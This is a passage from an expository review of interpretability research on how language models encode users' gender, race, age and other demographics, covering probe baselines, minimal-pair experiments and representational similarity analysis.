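As with the mention of a dress, the advice might not depend on the model's estimate of the user. A model might infer from boxing that the user is a man and suggest carpentry for that reason, or it might link boxing to carpentry directly because both are physical. The direct link is plausible, since Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the topic of real conversations predicted a model's advice far better than the user's demographics did. Separating the two explanations requires changing the model's activations. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also did this, but for simpler questions such as guessing the user's first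 name.

### Changing one feature at a time

A message about being a nanny differs from one about being a plumber in many ways at once. *What gives you away*, a blog post from August 2026, isolates single features with *minimal pairs*, two versions of a message that differ in one respect. The author started with 48 neutral messages about everyday topics such as cooking, travel and tech support. Ten kinds of edit, including adding an emoji, adding slang, complicating the grammar and switching from American to British spelling, produced 520 pairs. The author ran each pair through Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with probes that replicate those of Chen and colleagues and another for mood.

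The outcome is the change in the probe's *logit*, its score before the σ function turns it into a probability. Adding an emoji moved the gender logit by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.035 for a random edit. The emoji's z-score, which expresses its effect in units of chance variation, was 23.4. The z-scores for the other cues were 14.2 for explicit disclosure, 11.8 for emotional framing, 8.9 for slang, and 7.0 for changes to capitals, punctuation and spelling. For education, the strongest stylistic cue was complex grammar, with a z-score of 7.2, slightly higher than the 6.8 for explicit disclosure.

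The study also counts how often an edit changed the predicted category:

| Edit | Attribute | Pairs in which the category changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an emoji | Gender | 15% | always male to female |
| Adding an emoji | Socioeconomic status | 25% | not reported |
| Adding an emoji | Mood | 50% | not reported |
| Adding a price word | Socioeconomic status | 27% | "cheapest" generally lower, "five-star" higher |
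| Introducing typos | Education | 8% | lower, with one exception |
| Removing capitals or punctuation | Education | 7% | lower |

Expanding contractions and switching to British spelling had almost no effect on any attribute. This control shows that the probes don't respond to just any change in the text.

Probes read the last token, but the emoji's effect depended little on being near it. Moving the emoji from the end of a message to the middle kept 89% of the effect. Copying activations from one version of a message into the other, layer by layer, showed how the difference moved through the network. In the early layers it sat at the edited words. It then spread to the words that the two versions share and eventually reached the last token. The crossover came at around layer 16 for emojis and disclosure, and at around layer 6 for contractions.

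Luxury words changed the category in 6 of 10 pairs, and budget words in only 1 of 16. Chance would produce a split that lopsided only about 0.5% of the time, so the difference is probably real despite the small numbers. But the table's counts don't establish that luxury words move the score further than budget words do. A category changes when the score crosses a boundary, which depends on where the score started as well as how far it moved. If the neutral messages already scored close to the boundary with a higher class, a modest increase would change the category, while an equal decrease would not.

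### Why a mother can score as 50% male

The starting point matters most for gender, because the probe has a strong male default. A neutral question gives a probability of 0.94 that the user is male. "As a dad of three" gives 0.996, and "As a mum of three" gives 0.50. One reader of the post took the last figure as a sign that the method was broken. The logits show what happened:

| Message | Logit | Odds of male to female | Probability of male |
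|---|---|---|---|
| "As a dad of three" | +5.5 | 245 to 1 | 0.996 |
| Neutral question | +2.75 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| "As a mum of three" | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |

For the neutral question, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−2.75)) = 1 / 1.064, or 0.94. "Dad" adds 2.75 to the neutral logit and "mum" subtracts 2.75, so the two words are equally strong evidence in opposite directions. But "dad" raises the probability by less than 6 percentage points while "mum" lowers it by 44, because a probability of 0.94 has little room to rise.

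The word "mum" shifted the score a long way towards female, but the default was equally far towards male, so the reading was 0.50. Had the neutral question scored 0, the same shift would have given a 6% probability of male. A reading of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that the model classifies the mother as male or that the word had no effect.

An average emoji lowers a neutral message's score from +2.75 to about +2.13, and the probability of male from 0.94 to 0.89. The disclosure "mum of three" moves the score more than four times as far. The emoji still has a higher z-score than disclosure because the z-score measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how large it is in a given message. Every change of category ran from male to female because nearly every neutral message starts on the male side, where an edit that pushes towards male can't change the category.

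The post's most vivid example shows an unusually large emoji effect. A user asks how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight, and the probe classifies the user as male at 0.88. With one emoji added, it classifies the user as female at 0.90, and the model's reply focuses more on anxiety and reassurance. If female at 0.90 corresponds to male at 0.10, the logit for male fell by about 4.2, nearly seven times the average emoji effect. When the author steered the activations back towards male and left the emoji in place, the extra reassurance disappeared. The author warns against generalising from this one case.

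Some readings remain odd even after conversion to logits. "My husband and I" reads as slightly more male (0.97) than "My wife and I" (0.95), while "I have a husband" reads as female. The author suspects that mentioning a gendered person shifts the reading towards that person's gender, and that the size of the shift depends on the phrasing.

### Whether the default belongs to the probe

Another reader raised the more serious objection that the default might be a property of the probe rather than the language model. The probe could then still show which way a cue moves the estimate, but its absolute readings would mean little.

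The author gave two reasons to doubt that the probe itself was biased toward "male". Chen and colleagues trained their gender probe on equal numbers of men and women and reached 94% accuracy, so it should have no built-in preference. The model also answered "male" 78% of the time when the author asked it directly, after one neutral message, whether the user was male or female. In a further test, the probe classified the user as male in 85% of cases, and the author conceded that the difference might be a bias in the probe.

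The first reply is weak because balanced training data stops a probe from favouring men only on conversations like those it was trained on, and those included no neutral messages. If the invented women used many distinctive markers and the invented men wrote more plainly, the probe would learn to treat the absence of markers as a sign of a male user, and every neutral message would score as male. A probe with a "no information" class, like the one in *Reading Between the Prompts*, would be less prone to this error.

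The second reply is stronger, though asking a model directly can introduce a bias of its own. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, had three models write messages from users with given traits, such as "friendly and lazy", and then asked each model for its impression of the writer. When the question was about "me", the answers matched the traits only 48–57% of the time, close to guessing, because the models nearly always called the user warm and competent. The match rose to 60–81% when the question was about "the author of the following text".

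Still, the male default appears in many models without any probe. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions with no demographic cues, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?", and asked them to infer who was writing. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Most of the models that guessed a gender chose male far more often than female, and those that guessed a race nearly always chose White. They also tended to assume that the user was urban, well-educated and well-off. The prompt asked for a guess, so these results don't show that the models form such estimates unasked, but they make it less likely that the male default in Llama-3.2-3B comes entirely from the probe.

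The objection is also relevant to the replication. The author retrained the probes on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B and repeated all 520 pairs. Across the 50 combinations of ten kinds of edit and five attributes, the rank correlations with the original pattern were 0.91, 0.88 and 0.92. The post compares directions for 31 of these combinations, and all of them matched the original in all three models. The sizes of the shifts differed more. The emoji's z-score for gender was 22.4 in Gemma but below 10 in the other two.

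This agreement rules out a quirk of one small model, but the result could still come from a quirk of the training conversations if all four sets of probes learned from the same ones. If the invented women in those conversations used more emojis than the invented men, every probe would learn to associate emojis with women, regardless of what the language model does with them. The study also doesn't show that the readings are accurate. A reader asked whether the author had messages from people of known gender to test them on, and the discussion contains no answer.

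### Cues to race and ethnicity

Defaults matter at least as much for race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, signalled a Black user to three models in four ways: with an explicit label, a first name such as Tyrone, African American Vernacular English, or an earlier conversation by a Black participant. They then asked the models whether the user was Black, White or unknown. Two of the models gave these shares of "Black" answers:

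| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name (three lists of names) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

The third model, OLMo-2 7B, recognised the explicit label in 65.1% of cases and answered "White" to almost everything else. With no cue, LLaMA and OLMo-2 nearly always answered "White", while GPT-5.2 answered "unknown".

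Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probe, by contrast, separated Black from White last names almost perfectly. The models and names differ, but the results may diverge mainly because the two studies measure different things. AUC can be high even when the difference between groups is small, as long as it is consistent. A model answers "Black" only if the name shifts the score enough to overcome its default. A name could therefore shift the score every time and still leave the answer at "White", just as an average emoji leaves the gender reading at male.

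Tonneau and colleagues also tested how cues affect answers, using 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. For each kind of cue, they recorded how the answers shifted from those to the same requests without a cue. These shifts had a correlation of 0.98 between Black and White versions of the same kind of cue, but only 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same race. The kind of cue, such as a name or an earlier conversation, thus mattered more to how the answers shifted than the race it suggested. In 32.4% of cases, a study that used a single kind of cue would find a racial gap in the opposite direction from the one found with most cues.

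OLMo-2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers to dialect and standard English differed more than any other model's, by 4% to 8% depending on the task. Wording can therefore change an answer with no sign that the model has inferred anything about race. In seven of nine model-task combinations, however, the race the model named helped predict its answer, and did so better than the race the researchers had signalled.

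Dialect may also affect judgements that aren't about demographics. Deas and McKeown trained probes for how warm and how competent the writer of a message seems, two dimensions that psychologists use to describe stereotypes. The best probes had F1 scores between 75 and 90 out of 100, higher than a classifier that used only the words. African American Language was among the features that helped to predict these impressions, an effect that a probe for race alone would miss.

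Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, compared stated race with indirect cues in real clinical notes. The notes describe patients rather than chatbot users, but here too some sentences state the person's race and others mention only a language or country, such as the need for a Spanish interpreter. An indirect cue that works in one model may fail badly in another. When Hu and colleagues asked three models to infer race from the indirect sentences, Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen2.5-7B made that mistake 27 times and Mistral-7B four times, and Mistral's most common error was to label White patients as Black.

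They also trained separate probes on the two kinds of sentence, with accuracy of 90–94% for stated race and 76–82% for indirect cues. To see what the probes had learned, they multiplied each probe's direction by the matrix the model uses to score its vocabulary, and looked at which words scored highest. For stated race, these included "Asian" and "African". For White patients with indirect cues, they included "Russian", "Moscow" and "Kremlin", because Russian was the most common language among the White patients in the notes. That direction was labelled "White" but mostly tracked a connection to Russia and its neighbours.

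## What a high probe score does and does not show

The probe whose "White" direction tracked Russia was still right about four times in five. Accuracy measures how often a probe matches the labels, but not what it relies on. The usual suspicion is that it relies on the words in the conversation. If a user mentions her prom dress, a program that only counts words can predict that she is a teenage girl. A probe might make the same prediction from traces of those words in the activations, and its accuracy would then reflect the conversations more than the model.

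The same suspicion applies to other kinds of probe. *False Sense of Security* (2025) compared probes that detect malicious requests with Naive Bayes, an older method that needs only counts of words and short phrases. Naive Bayes scored between 0.84 and 1.00, mostly above 0.95, which was close to the probes' scores. But some probes do much better than word counts, so each probe needs its own comparison. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a classifier based on word statistics and trained on synthetic examples did significantly worse than the probe on other datasets.

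### Floor, ceiling and headroom

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The *floor* is the best prediction of the attribute from some restricted information, in this case the surface wording. The *ceiling* is the best prediction that the full input could support. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

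U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a floor of 0.60 and a ceiling of 0.90, a probe that scores 0.75 has a U of 0.5. A probe can also score below the floor, which makes U negative, because the activation at one token may have lost information that the text contains.

For a numerical target T, such as age in years, the floor is 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T), where O is the restricted information. This is the share of the variance in T that O explains. The ceiling uses the same formula with the full input in place of O. For categories such as gender, the floor and ceiling are measured by accuracy instead.

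The model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about the user than the text does. According to Garg, a probe can still score above the floor because the floor measures only what a simple classifier can learn from the wording using the probe's training examples. For example, a word counter can't use the name "Molly" if it wasn't in those examples, but the name appeared many times in the language model's own training data. Headroom is the room for this kind of contribution, whether it comes from the model's earlier training or from its processing of the conversation.

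The floor therefore depends on the classifier, and a better classifier might raise it. Garg recommends choosing the restricted information before looking at the probe scores. If no choice is obvious, researchers should report several floors, each built from more information than the last.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Its probe had to identify which of ten emotions a description expressed, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The probe reached 63.6%, compared with 54.6% for a classifier that used only word frequencies and 54.5% for a probe on the model's input embeddings, which no layer had yet processed. The probe was almost 54 points above chance but only nine above the word-frequency classifier. If the ceiling is 100%, U is 9.0 / 45.4, or 0.20.

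### Chen and colleagues' probes against the wording

Garg computed floors for the probes that Chen and colleagues trained on invented users, by training a classifier on the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released. The classifier saw only *n-grams* (runs of one or two words, or of two to four characters), weighted so that those found in most conversations counted less. Garg trained it on 80% of the conversations, using part of that 80% to choose the type of classifier, and had it predict the attribute in the other 20%.

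| Attribute | Chance | Floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.14 |

The reading probes all score within the floor's 95% interval, the range of values consistent with the test sample, though the gender and education scores are at its edge. The control probes, which read the activation before the chatbot answers, all score below the floor.

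Gender looks the most favourable. The table gives U as 0.27, calculated from unrounded figures; the rounded ones give U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25. But the probe could have recovered nearly half of the headroom or none of it, because U rises to 0.05 / 0.11, or 0.45, if the true floor is 0.89 and falls to zero if it is 0.94. With so little headroom, a dozen test conversations can change the answer, so Garg relies on the raw comparison and not on U.

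The cues are in what the invented users write. The floor is still 0.91 to 0.98 when the classifier is given only the users' messages. Garg also trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat. The floor fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. Garg takes this drop as a sign that part of the cue is the style of the model that wrote the text.

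That explanation fits age and socioeconomic status better than gender. A classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations reached 0.93 for age and 0.97 for status, so changing the source lowered those scores by several points. For gender it reached only 0.77, about the same as after the change of source. Llama-2-Chat's invented men and women seem to be harder to tell apart by wording in the first place. A gender probe could beat the classifier by up to 23 points on those conversations, compared with eight on the pooled set. Its score on those conversations alone would be much more informative, but the published scores pool both sources.

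Garg concludes that the scores can neither establish nor rule out a user model. On conversations written to make the attribute obvious, probes could score about 0.94 both on a language model that forms a detailed picture of its user and on one whose activations hold only traces of words, so a high score can't show which kind of model was probed.

### A probe that clears its floor

The same method gives a very different result for some of Marks and Tegmark's probes, which separate true statements from false ones. Two of their datasets consist of claims that one number is larger or smaller than another. Wording alone predicts whether these claims are true with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, presumably because a claim that ninety-something is larger than another number is usually true. A high probe score on these datasets would therefore be weak evidence that a model represents truth.

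But Marks and Tegmark also took probes trained on the number claims and applied them to claims about what Spanish words mean in English. What a classifier learned about number words is useless there, so the floor drops to 0.49, close to the 0.50 expected by chance. The probes scored 0.97 in both the 13-billion and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. U is therefore (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.94, and the wording doesn't explain this result.

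Not every transfer worked. When probes trained on "larger" claims were tested on "smaller" claims, they scored 0.07 and 0.55. The floor was 0.00, because every cue pointed to the wrong answer. So a floor isn't necessarily at chance just because the test material is new.

### How well the replies hold up

A rise in the accuracy of user-model probes with depth is weak evidence that the network computes something about the user, because accuracy would also rise if attention only collected words. A fairer baseline is a probe on the average of the input embeddings over the whole text, which includes every word before any processing. If probes on deep layers are much more accurate than this baseline, the network has done more than collect words. Chen and colleagues did not report this comparison.

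Causal tests provide better evidence than probe scores, but they test what happens to the output when someone moves a direction. Chen and colleagues report in their 2025 workshop paper that changing the user representation altered the replies to 120 requests in the same way as stating the attribute in the text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti pushed activations along their gender direction and changed the models' answers to "do you think my first name is Luna or Max?" A direction that only recorded stray words unrelated to gender would be unlikely to do this. These results support the claim that the direction affects the output, but they don't show how much the model had inferred about an ordinary user before anyone intervened.

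The strongest evidence that probes detect more than particular words comes from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who trained probes on explicit disclosures such as "I'm a woman" and found that they separated male from female first names almost perfectly. A word counter trained on those sentences would have learned nothing about Connor or Molly. It would probably score near chance on the names, so word counts would explain almost none of the probes' accuracy above chance.

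But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reported no floor, and the number claims show why someone should compute it. A classifier that uses runs of characters might, for instance, treat the "man" in "Norman" as evidence that the user is male. A probe on the model's input embeddings would set a more demanding floor. Older word embeddings already had a gender direction, so the input embedding for "Molly" may lie towards the female side before any layer has processed it. If this probe did as well on names as the original one, the result would show what the model knows about the name, but not whether it had drawn any conclusion about the user.

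Chen and colleagues found a similar result for real people. Their gender probes, trained only on synthetic chats, were right 89.5% of the time on comments by Reddit users who had reported their gender. This suggests that the probes learned more than how GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat portray men and women. But they may still be relying on word choice, because Reddit users also mention wives, husbands and dresses. An n-gram classifier trained on the same synthetic chats and tested on the same comments would show how much of the 89.5% the wording explains, but the workshop poster gives no such figure.

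### Real conversations and the pull of topic

Real users may reveal so little about themselves that nobody could identify them from the text, whereas invented users reveal too much. Neplenbroek and colleagues used two collections of real conversations in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*. One is the collection in which most openings were supplied, where the probes for Gemma generally stayed below a macro F1 of 0.3. The other, PRISM, contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Participants chose their topics, although the organisers asked some of them to pick a controversial subject or one related to their values.

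For each attribute, the researchers trained one probe on all the groups and another on two groups of equal size. The two groups were often far apart, such as users aged 18–24 and users over 55. In some of the later layers, most probes beat both random guessing and always naming the largest group. The best macro F1 scores were about 0.4 with all groups. With two groups, they were about 0.7, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to read.

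They also asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to infer PRISM users' attributes from the text. The scores below are micro F1, which equals the percentage of correct answers when each user gets exactly one label. These scores measure the model's stated guesses, not a probe's predictions.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Random guessing | Always the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 50.0 | 58.9 |
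| Gender | 58.6 | 33.3 | 49.8 |
| Age | 50.5 | 33.3 | 52.8 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 25.0 | 59.3 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 25.0 | 59.9 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 25.0 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 33.3 | 59.7 |

Most of these scores compare well with random guessing, but only those for English proficiency and gender are higher than always guessing the largest group would achieve. For ethnicity, the 68.4% accuracy is lower than that of labeling everyone White. Kimi's guesses were also heavily skewed toward common groups, and it never placed a user in the oldest age group.

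Low probe scores outside the laboratory also don't establish that language models lack a meaningful user model there, because nobody knows the ceiling, the highest score the available information allows. *How High Is 0.6?* gives an example where the ceiling is known exactly. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several simulated studies, and probed them for a quantity they needed along the way. When the data became noisier, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. U, which measures where the score lies between the floor and the ceiling, went from 0.78 to 0.82. The network was extracting about the same share of a smaller amount of information. Similarly, someone who asks for a recipe may reveal almost nothing about their religion, in which case a low score on a probe for religion would be the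 right result.

Topic is also a confound in real conversations, and it is hard to remove. In PRISM, younger users talked more often about job searches, and older users about elections and climate change. Women more often discussed recipes, travel and holiday planning, while men more often discussed artificial intelligence, sport and music. A probe for age could therefore beat the baselines by detecting that a conversation is about finding a job, using topic as a proxy for age.

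Neplenbroek and colleagues showed that topic has this role in the advice that models give. They attached questions about salary, benefits, health, law and politics to the end of the conversations and compared the answers. For Gemma, the average gap in recommended salary was:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different demographic groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

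Changing the topic widens the gap by more than $170, while changing the group widens it by at most $14. Job-search conversations led to lower salary recommendations, which helps explain why younger users received slightly lower recommendations on average.

However, when the researchers added topic to their regressions, the weight of the demographic features typically fell by about 14%, so most of their small influence on the models' advice remained. The regressions don't test whether topic explains the probe scores. The study compares its probes only with random guessing and with always guessing the largest group, not with a baseline that uses wording alone.

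In the collection with supplied openings, the organisers assigned most openings at random, so the opening topic can't reveal much about the user. Probes for most attributes still beat the baselines in later layers, so they must rely on something other than the choice of opening. It could be as simple as spelling or vocabulary in the later messages.

### Control tasks and probe capacity

A probe can also score highly because it has learned the task itself, since a large enough probe can learn almost any task from activations that merely preserve the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by comparing a probe's accuracy on two tasks. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence,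 so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural network gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 21 points on the meaningless one. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about the activations, which is one reason most work on user models uses linear probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random label, as the meaningless task does, removes the ambiguity of real language and may produce a trivial task unlike any that matters.

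For whole conversations, the usual control is to shuffle the training labels. In the emotion study, this reduced accuracy to 10.6%, almost exactly chance. Passing this control shows that the probe's accuracy depends on a real connection between text and label. The wording can provide that connection, so a probe may be highly selective, failing completely on shuffled labels, and still do no better than its floor.

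### A test for one attribute

To test whether a chatbot's activations hold more information about users' gender than the wording reveals, researchers would need real conversations from people who have reported their gender, with opening topics assigned at random. They would remove conversations that state or strongly imply the user's gender, as in "my husband and I", and keep each person's conversations together when splitting the data. They would also choose the layer to probe in advance. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes models for information about who wrote a text, compares models at two thirds of their depth, so the probe doesn't benefit from a search for the best layer.

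That study also compares its probes with a good set of baselines, using the same cross-validation for all of them. The baselines are classifiers based on runs of characters, runs of words, 14 surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation, and the average input embedding. For gender, we would add a classifier based on the opening topic and the rule of always guessing the larger group. We would also repeat the comparison with increasing numbers of training conversations. If the baseline scores are still rising at the largest size, some of the probes' apparent advantage comes from baseline classifiers that haven't seen enough text.

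Two classifiers with the same accuracy can be right about different people, so comparing the probe with each floor is not quite enough. A third classifier should receive both the wording and the activations, to test whether the activations add information. Garg did this for the Othello network, using a record of which player had placed each disc in place of the wording. Adding the activations left accuracy at 0.77 when pieces were labelled black or white, but raised it from 0.81 to 0.99 when they were labelled "mine" or "yours".

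The ceiling is the hardest part to set. Setting it to 1, as Garg did for the published probes, makes no sense for a conversation about cafés. Researchers can instead use the best score that any reader achieves, either a panel of people or a strong model trained on many labelled conversations. The true ceiling may be higher, in which case U would be too large. If even the best reader can't beat the floor, the researchers can't answer the question with these conversations and need more revealing ones.

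Suppose a classifier using wording alone identifies users' gender with an accuracy of 0.62, one using wording plus activations reaches 0.70, and the best reader reaches 0.75. Adding the activations then closes 0.08 of the 0.13 gap, or about 60%. With 1,220 people, each tested once, and two classifiers that disagree on about a fifth of them, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.5 points. A gain of eight points would therefore be clear evidence that the activations hold information about gender that simple classifiers could not learn from the same conversations. If the combined classifier stayed at 0.62 while the reader reached 0.75, that would be evidence against a linearly readable representation of the user's gender at that layer, in conversations of that kind.

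## How groups of people are arranged in the space

A probe finds a boundary between groups but doesn't show which groups a model places close together. Probes might separate younger Democrats, older Democrats and older Republicans perfectly in two models, even though one model places the two groups of Democrats close together and the other places the two older groups close together. Researchers have to compare the distances between groups to tell these models apart.

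### Comparing distances instead of coordinates

Researchers can compare how survey answers and activations arrange groups of people by listing the distances between groups in each space and checking how closely the two lists match. They compare distances because the two spaces have no coordinates in common. This method is called *representational similarity analysis*, and Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced it in 2008 to study brain recordings. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) explains that researchers have since used it to compare brains across people and species, and to compare brains with artificial networks.

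Suppose a survey asks whether the government should spend more, the same or less, and a model with two-dimensional activations represents the same three groups:

| Group | More | Same | Less | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger Democrats | 60% | 30% | 10% | (1, 0) |
| Older Democrats | 50% | 30% | 20% | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Older Republicans | 10% | 30% | 60% | (0, 1) |

For the survey, we can use the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest amount of movement along the answer scale that turns one group's answers into another's. To turn the younger Democrats' answers into the older Democrats', 10% of the younger group have to move two steps, from "more" to "less", so the distance is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. For the activations, we can use one minus the cosine similarity.

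| Pair | Survey distance | Activation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Younger and older Democrats | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Older Democrats and older Republicans | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Younger Democrats and older Republicans | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The pairs are in the same order in both columns, so the columns' rank correlation is 1, although the middle distances differ. If the older Republicans' activation moved to (0.96, 0.28), between the two groups of Democrats, the activation distances would become 0.2, 0.064 and 0.04. This would reverse the order and give a correlation of −1. A linear probe could still separate each group from the other two.

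Three distances have only six possible orders, so a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six. Real studies need many more than three groups. Each group appears in several pairs, so the distances aren't independent. Researchers therefore test the correlation by shuffling the group names many times and recomputing the correlation after each shuffle.

### A map of survey groups inside Mistral-7B

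*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) applied this method to 169 groups of Americans. Each group, or cell, combines two attributes, such as Asian and Hindu, or aged 18–29 and Democrat. The real answers came from 15 waves of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Every cell had at least 30 respondents, and the median was 132. For each pair of cells, Robbani averaged the Wasserstein distance over up to 300 questions.

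Robbani described each cell to Mistral-7B in four ways. One template states a survey respondent's age group and party in a sentence, and another sets them out as a profile. The prompts describe a group rather than present a conversation with one of its members, so the model doesn't have to infer anything about a user. One template uses the first person ("I am answering this survey"), but Mistral-7B is a base model, which continues text and has no separate role for a user. The results therefore concern what the model encodes about kinds of people, not how it represents a user.

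Robbani compared activations at the prompt's last token in 1,089 locations: 33 points along the residual stream, the outputs of 32 feed-forward networks (the small networks that follow each attention step), and 1,024 *attention heads*. Each attention step in this model has 32 heads that work in parallel, and each head outputs 128 numbers.

| Attributes combined | Best residual stream location | Best head | Best head, corrected for selection |
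|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Religion and party | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.41–0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30–0.41 |
| Race and religion | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 |

The last column is needed because the highest of 1,024 correlations is partly due to chance. When Robbani shuffled the cell names, the best head still reached a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46 in one shuffle out of twenty. With the real names, the best head scored higher than this for all six combinations. To estimate how strong the match is without the effect of chance, Robbani chose the best head using three templates and scored it on the fourth, or chose it using half of the cells and scored it on the other half.

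The best head beat the residual stream in every combination, and in five of the six when both went through the same correction. This is probably because the residual stream adds up the outputs of all the heads and feed-forward networks, which can hide a pattern that only a few heads carry. But distances might also be more reliable in a head's 128 dimensions than in the 4,096 of this model's residual stream. Robbani tested this with 1,024 random 128-dimensional projections of the residual stream. For religion and party, the projections scored 0.18, close to the full stream's 0.17 and far below the heads' 0.44, so the number of dimensions doesn't explain the heads' advantage. The exception was education and income, where all three scored about 0.5.

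As with probes, wording is a concern. The prompts for different cells differ only in labels such as "Democrat" and "Hindu", so the map might merely reflect how similar those labels are. Robbani measured their similarity with a small sentence encoder, a separate model that turns text into vectors. The encoder's distances alone had correlations of 0.21 to 0.64 with the survey. After Robbani removed the contribution of these distances from the score of one head (layer 11, head 16), the head's correlation with the survey was still between 0.35 and 0.59 for five combinations, though for education and income it fell from 0.67 to 0.35. For race and religion it fell to 0.23, which could be chance (p = 0.056).

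Before this adjustment, the same head had significant correlations in all six combinations, from 0.33 to 0.67. Robbani had noticed it because it kept appearing among the best heads, so the test was not fully independent. However, a head in layer 33 of Qwen3-8B-Base and of two models derived from it showed a similar pattern in five of the six combinations.

Even a perfect map would have a correlation below 1, because survey samples are noisy and the activations change with the template. Robbani estimated the highest achievable correlation at 0.84 to 0.96. The layer 11 head reached about 70% of that limit for the four strongest combinations, but only 39% for race and religion. That combination was also unstable, with a correlation at its best head of 0.16 for one template and 0.45 for another.

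### Whether the answers depend on the map

To test whether Mistral-7B uses this information, Robbani added opinion questions to the prompts and read the predicted answers from the probabilities of the option letters. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the predictions by about 0.004 on the Wasserstein scale, which is under 2% of their average error of about 0.37. In one example, survey respondents aged 18–29 and 50–64 differed by 11 percentage points, but the model's predictions for them differed by only 1.7 points. On another set of questions, the shift was 3.2% of the error for Mistral-7B and 3.9% for a version trained to follow instructions.

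Robbani then replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in one layer, at the token that states the identity, with those from another group's prompt. He measured whether the prediction moved towards that group's real answers. Each combination had 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per pair. The table shows the results for layer 11, which Robbani had chosen beforehand, next to the correlations for the layer 11 head with and without an opinion question in the prompt.

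| Attributes combined | Map without a question | Map with a question | p-value for the effect of layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Race and party | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Race and ideology | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.002 |
| Race and religion | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.27 |

Only the effect for race and ideology remains statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, although this combination has one of the least faithful maps. Robbani concludes that a faithful map and a causal effect on the answers are separate properties.

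The contrast is less sharp than the p-values suggest. The intervention recovered 42% of the shift that replacing the whole identity produces for race and ideology, and 41% for age and party, so the two combinations differ mainly in how consistent the effect was across the 12 pairs. Education and income is a better counterexample, with a good map and no clear effect. But its map nearly disappears once the prompt contains a question, so the model may have little of it left to use when answering. With a question present, race and religion has the best map and also shows no clear effect, so the mismatch between maps and effects remains. Six combinations are too few to estimate how the two are related, and changing one layer could miss information that several layers carry.

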